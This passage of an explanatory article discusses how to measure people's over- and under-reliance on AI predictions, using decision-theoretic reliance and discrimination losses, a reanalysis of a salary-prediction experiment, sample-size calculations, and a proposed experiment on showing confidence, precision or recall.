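In the salary experiment, participants rated their reliance below 3 out of 7 in 29% of the trials where they agreed with the model. Much of that agreement was therefore probably coincidence. When participants switched, their reliance ratings were about 66% higher than in other trials, but their trust ratings were only about 8% higher, so a trust scale would have missed most of that change in behaviour.

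Final accuracy matters most to an organisation. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that some studies check only whether people and the model together do better than people alone. This comparison shows whether the model's help was worthwhile, but not which mistakes a better display could prevent.

### Comparing people with an ideal user

Counting over-reliance and under-reliance has a weakness, because both are defined by how decisions turn out. If an adjuster follows a prediction that has a 90% chance of being right and the prediction is wrong, the usual definition counts this as over-reliance, even though the choice was sensible.

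Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead compare people with an ideal user who has the same information. This user knows how likely the person's first answer and the model's answer are to be right, given everything on the screen, and always chooses the likelier one. The comparison needs four scores:

- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, which are to follow the model every time and to keep the first answer every time.
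- The benchmark is the ideal user's score.
- The restricted benchmark is the ideal user's score if they must follow the model as often as real people did, but can choose the cases.
- The actual score is what real people achieved.

Guo and colleagues use these scores to split people's shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (benchmark − restricted benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (restricted benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

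Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

Suppose three teams of adjusters each disagree with a model on 100 claims, 50 about cars and 50 about travel. The model is right on 40 of the car claims and 10 of the travel claims. Within each kind of claim, the teams can't tell the model's correct predictions from its wrong ones. The ideal user therefore follows the model on every car claim and no travel claim, and gets 80 right. A user who always follows it gets 50 right, as does one who never follows it.

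| Team | Car claims followed | Travel claims followed | Switching rate | Right decisions | Restricted benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 5 | 50% | 74 | 80 |
| B | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50 | 80 |
| C | 45 | 35 | 80% | 56 | 62 |

Teams A and B both follow the model as often as the ideal user does, so neither has any reliance loss. Team A makes 24 more right decisions than team B, so its discrimination loss is 20% (6 ÷ 30) and team B's is 100% (30 ÷ 30). Team C distinguishes car claims from travel claims, so its discrimination loss is also 20%, but it follows the model too often, which gives it a reliance loss of 60%.

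Even the ideal user gets 20 claims wrong, following a wrong prediction on 10 of them and rejecting a right one on the other 10. No display of this information could prevent all of these mistakes, so an experimenter would be wrong to treat every one as a fault in the display.

A class-level rate could reduce either kind of loss. People who trust a model too much may follow it less often when they see a low rate. If the model is much better at one class than another, the rates may also lead people to rely more on its predictions of the stronger class.

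Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with a model's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the model too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the model more often than the ideal user would have, but this reliance loss was small. The discrimination loss, from following the model on the wrong questions, was far larger. Showing people a figure that only lowered their general trust in the model would therefore have recovered very little of the total loss.

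A second reanalysis, of an experiment in which Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, gives a more favorable result for general figures. Reliance loss was similar whether people saw the model's accuracy or a heatmap explaining its prediction, but discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy. This is odd, because the accuracy was the same for every review, so people couldn't use it to decide which predictions to doubt. Guo and colleagues suggest that it helped by linking the model's answers to the truth, which the heatmap didn't do. They also judge the experiment poorly suited to studying how people and models complement each other, because the model was so much better than the people that the ideal user gained little from people's own answers.

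The ideal user's score is hard to estimate when every case is different, because a simulated user can score too well by learning the right answer to each case. To guard against this, Guo and colleagues also group similar cases and use held-out data to choose the number of groups. Discrimination loss can arise because people misjudge the model's chance of being right or their own, and the framework doesn't separate these two causes.

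### Good and bad switches in the salary experiment

In the salary experiment, when people switched their answer, they were right less often if they had seen class-level rates as well as confidence. This result leaves out the cases where people disagreed with the model and kept their first answer, so it isn't enough to conclude that the rates did harm.

Papantonis and Belle don't report those, but they can be estimated from the published totals. The estimate below assumes that each group had 28 people and that the model was right on exactly 75% of each group's trials:

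| | Confidence | Class rates added |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the model was right | 39 of 80 (49%) | 37 of 65 (57%) |
| Switched when the model was wrong | 19 of 76 (25%) | 27 of 77 (35%) |
| Right after switching | 39 of 58 (67%) | 37 of 64 (58%) |
| Right at the end, all disagreements | 96 of 156 (62%) | 87 of 142 (61%) |

On this estimate, people shown the class-level rates followed the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The gap between how often they followed right answers and how often they followed wrong ones, a rough measure of how well people chose, was 24 points with confidence alone and 22 points with the class rates added. The two groups also ended up right in almost the same share of their disagreements with the model. The class rates therefore seem to have made people more willing to switch to its answer, but not much better or worse at choosing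 when to do so.

The confidence group beat the baseline by 16 answers, and the group with class rates beat it by 10. The published totals aren't enough to calculate how much better an ideal user would have done, because that depends on how people and the model performed on each profile. Papantonis and Belle offer their raw data on request, so other researchers could work this out.

### How many switches a reliable comparison needs

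The gap of 9.4 points in accuracy after switching has a 95% interval from about −8 to +27 points. The following calculation, which is not in either version of the paper, estimates how many switches an experiment would need to detect a true gap of that size four times in five (80% power), using the usual 5% threshold for significance. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of switches per group is

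n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

Reliably detecting a difference between success rates of 67.24% and 57.81% would take about 410 switches per group. The salary experiment had about 60, enough to detect a gap of that size only about one time in five. Participants switched roughly twice each, so an experiment would need 180 to 200 people per group, and the salary experiment had 28.

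The formula treats every switch as independent, but the results of two switches by the same person are likely to be correlated. A correlation of 0.1 would raise the number needed by about 12%, to 460. Participants also judged profiles from the same set of 56, so a few unusual profiles could drive the result even with more participants.

Even 410 switches per group would only show how the display affects accuracy after switching. A display can encourage people to take more chances, which can lower their accuracy after switching without changing their overall accuracy. Researchers need to compare final accuracy to judge whether the display improves decisions.

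### Whether high-confidence predictions were right more often

People who saw class-level rates also responded less to the model's confidence. Whether that was a mistake depends on how often high-confidence and low-confidence predictions were right in the trials. Papantonis and Belle give the model's accuracy on their profiles only as 75% overall. Half the predictions had high confidence and half had low, so very different accuracies fit that total:

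| High-confidence predictions right | Low-confidence predictions right | Effect of paying less attention to confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | People lose useful information |
| 75% | 75% | People lose nothing |
| 70% | 80% | People avoid being misled |

The first row is what we would expect from a well-calibrated model, since the low scores were at most 65% and the high scores at least 80%. But the way the researchers selected profiles could have weakened the link between confidence and accuracy.

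The preprint's appendix contains one hint that the model's high-confidence predictions were right more often than its low-confidence ones. People who saw only predictions couldn't know the model's confidence, yet its help raised their accuracy by 13.4 points on high-confidence profiles and by 1.3 points on low-confidence ones. However, the confidence group gained about equally on both kinds of profile (4.0 and 4.9 points), and Papantonis and Belle suspect that the prediction-only group's result may be noise.

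Nobody can tell whether the weaker response to confidence was good or bad without knowing the model's accuracy at each level of confidence. The researchers could settle this by publishing those two percentages, ideally for each predicted class as well as overall.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Lai and colleagues complain that studies usually test one or a few kinds of help at a time, which leaves designers with little idea of how to combine them. To find out whether a class-level rate improves on confidence, an experiment would need four displays. Suppose a model has 75% confidence in every prediction and gives these results on a test set of 1,000 cases:

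| | Truly yes | Truly no | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts "yes" | 240 | 240 | 480 | 50% |
| Model predicts "no" | 10 | 510 | 520 | 98% |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 | |
| Recall | 96% | 68% | | |

Beside a "yes" prediction, the four groups would see:

| Display | What people see |
|---|---|
| Confidence only | 75% confidence |
| Recall added | 75% confidence, and "Of the true yes cases, the model finds 96%" |
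| Precision added | 75% confidence, and "When the model predicts yes, it is right 50% of the time" |
| Score corrected by class | 50% confidence |

This model suits the experiment because its recall is higher for "yes" and its precision is higher for "no". If both were higher for the same class, people who mistook recall for precision might make the right decisions by accident.

The experimenter would also vary the original score's calibration and the mix of classes. The score would be calibrated within each predicted class for half the groups, and right on average but wrong for each class, as in the example, for the other half. Half the groups would see cases with the test set's mix of classes (25% "yes"), and half would see an even mix. This makes sixteen groups. Correcting a score that is already calibrated by class changes nothing, so two pairs of groups would see identical displays,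 and any difference within a pair would show how much results vary by chance.

It is worth calculating beforehand how much a display could help. Suppose people are right 70% of the time when they decide alone, and follow the model only when they think its chance is higher than that:

| Figure taken as the chance of being right | Accuracy with 25% "yes" | Accuracy with 50% "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence (75% for every prediction) | 75.0% | 82.0% |
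| Test-set precision (50% for "yes", 98% for "no") | 84.6% | 78.8% |
| Recall misread as precision (96% for "yes", 68% for "no") | 60.4% | 73.2% |

Precision helps a great deal when the mix of classes matches the test set and does some harm when it doesn't. Misreading recall does harm in both cases. The corrected score would lead to the same decisions as precision here, so if real people did better with it, that would probably be because one number is easier to use than two.

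Real people would respond less consistently, so the experiment should be able to detect a smaller gain, such as an increase from 75% to 78%. The same formula gives about 3,130 trials per group, which is 78 people doing 40 trials each, or about 140 people if answers by the same person have a correlation of 0.02. Sixteen groups of that larger size would need about 2,200 people. Testing whether precision helps more with one kind of score than with another would take about twice as many people per group to detect a difference of the same size.

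Participants should judge some cases before they see any display, so that the experimenter can distinguish the display's effect from differences that already existed between groups. The experimenter should draw cases at random within each class, to preserve the model's recall, and report the model's accuracy for every combination of predicted class and confidence. Participants should earn money for each right answer.

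Participants also need to answer each case before seeing the model's help, so that researchers can count how often they switch, but answering first may change what they do. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) on predicting rearrests. People who answered before seeing the model's recommendation followed it at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Adding a smaller set of groups that see the model's help immediately would show whether answering first affects the comparison.

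Each view predicts a different pattern of final accuracy:

| View | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Add a class-level rate | Precision improves on confidence alone when the score is wrong for each class | Precision makes no difference, or the corrected score does better |
| Show confidence alone | Precision adds nothing to a score calibrated by class, and the corrected score does at least as well as two numbers | Precision improves decisions even beside a score calibrated by class |
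| Don't show recall | People with recall do worse than people with confidence alone | People with recall do as well as people with precision |

The groups with the test set's mix of classes test the first two views most fairly, because every figure on their screens is up to date. If showing precision helped these groups but did harm in groups with an even mix, developers would have to recalculate precision whenever the mix changed. If showing precision made no difference in any group, and the results ruled out a gain of 3 points, designers could leave it out.
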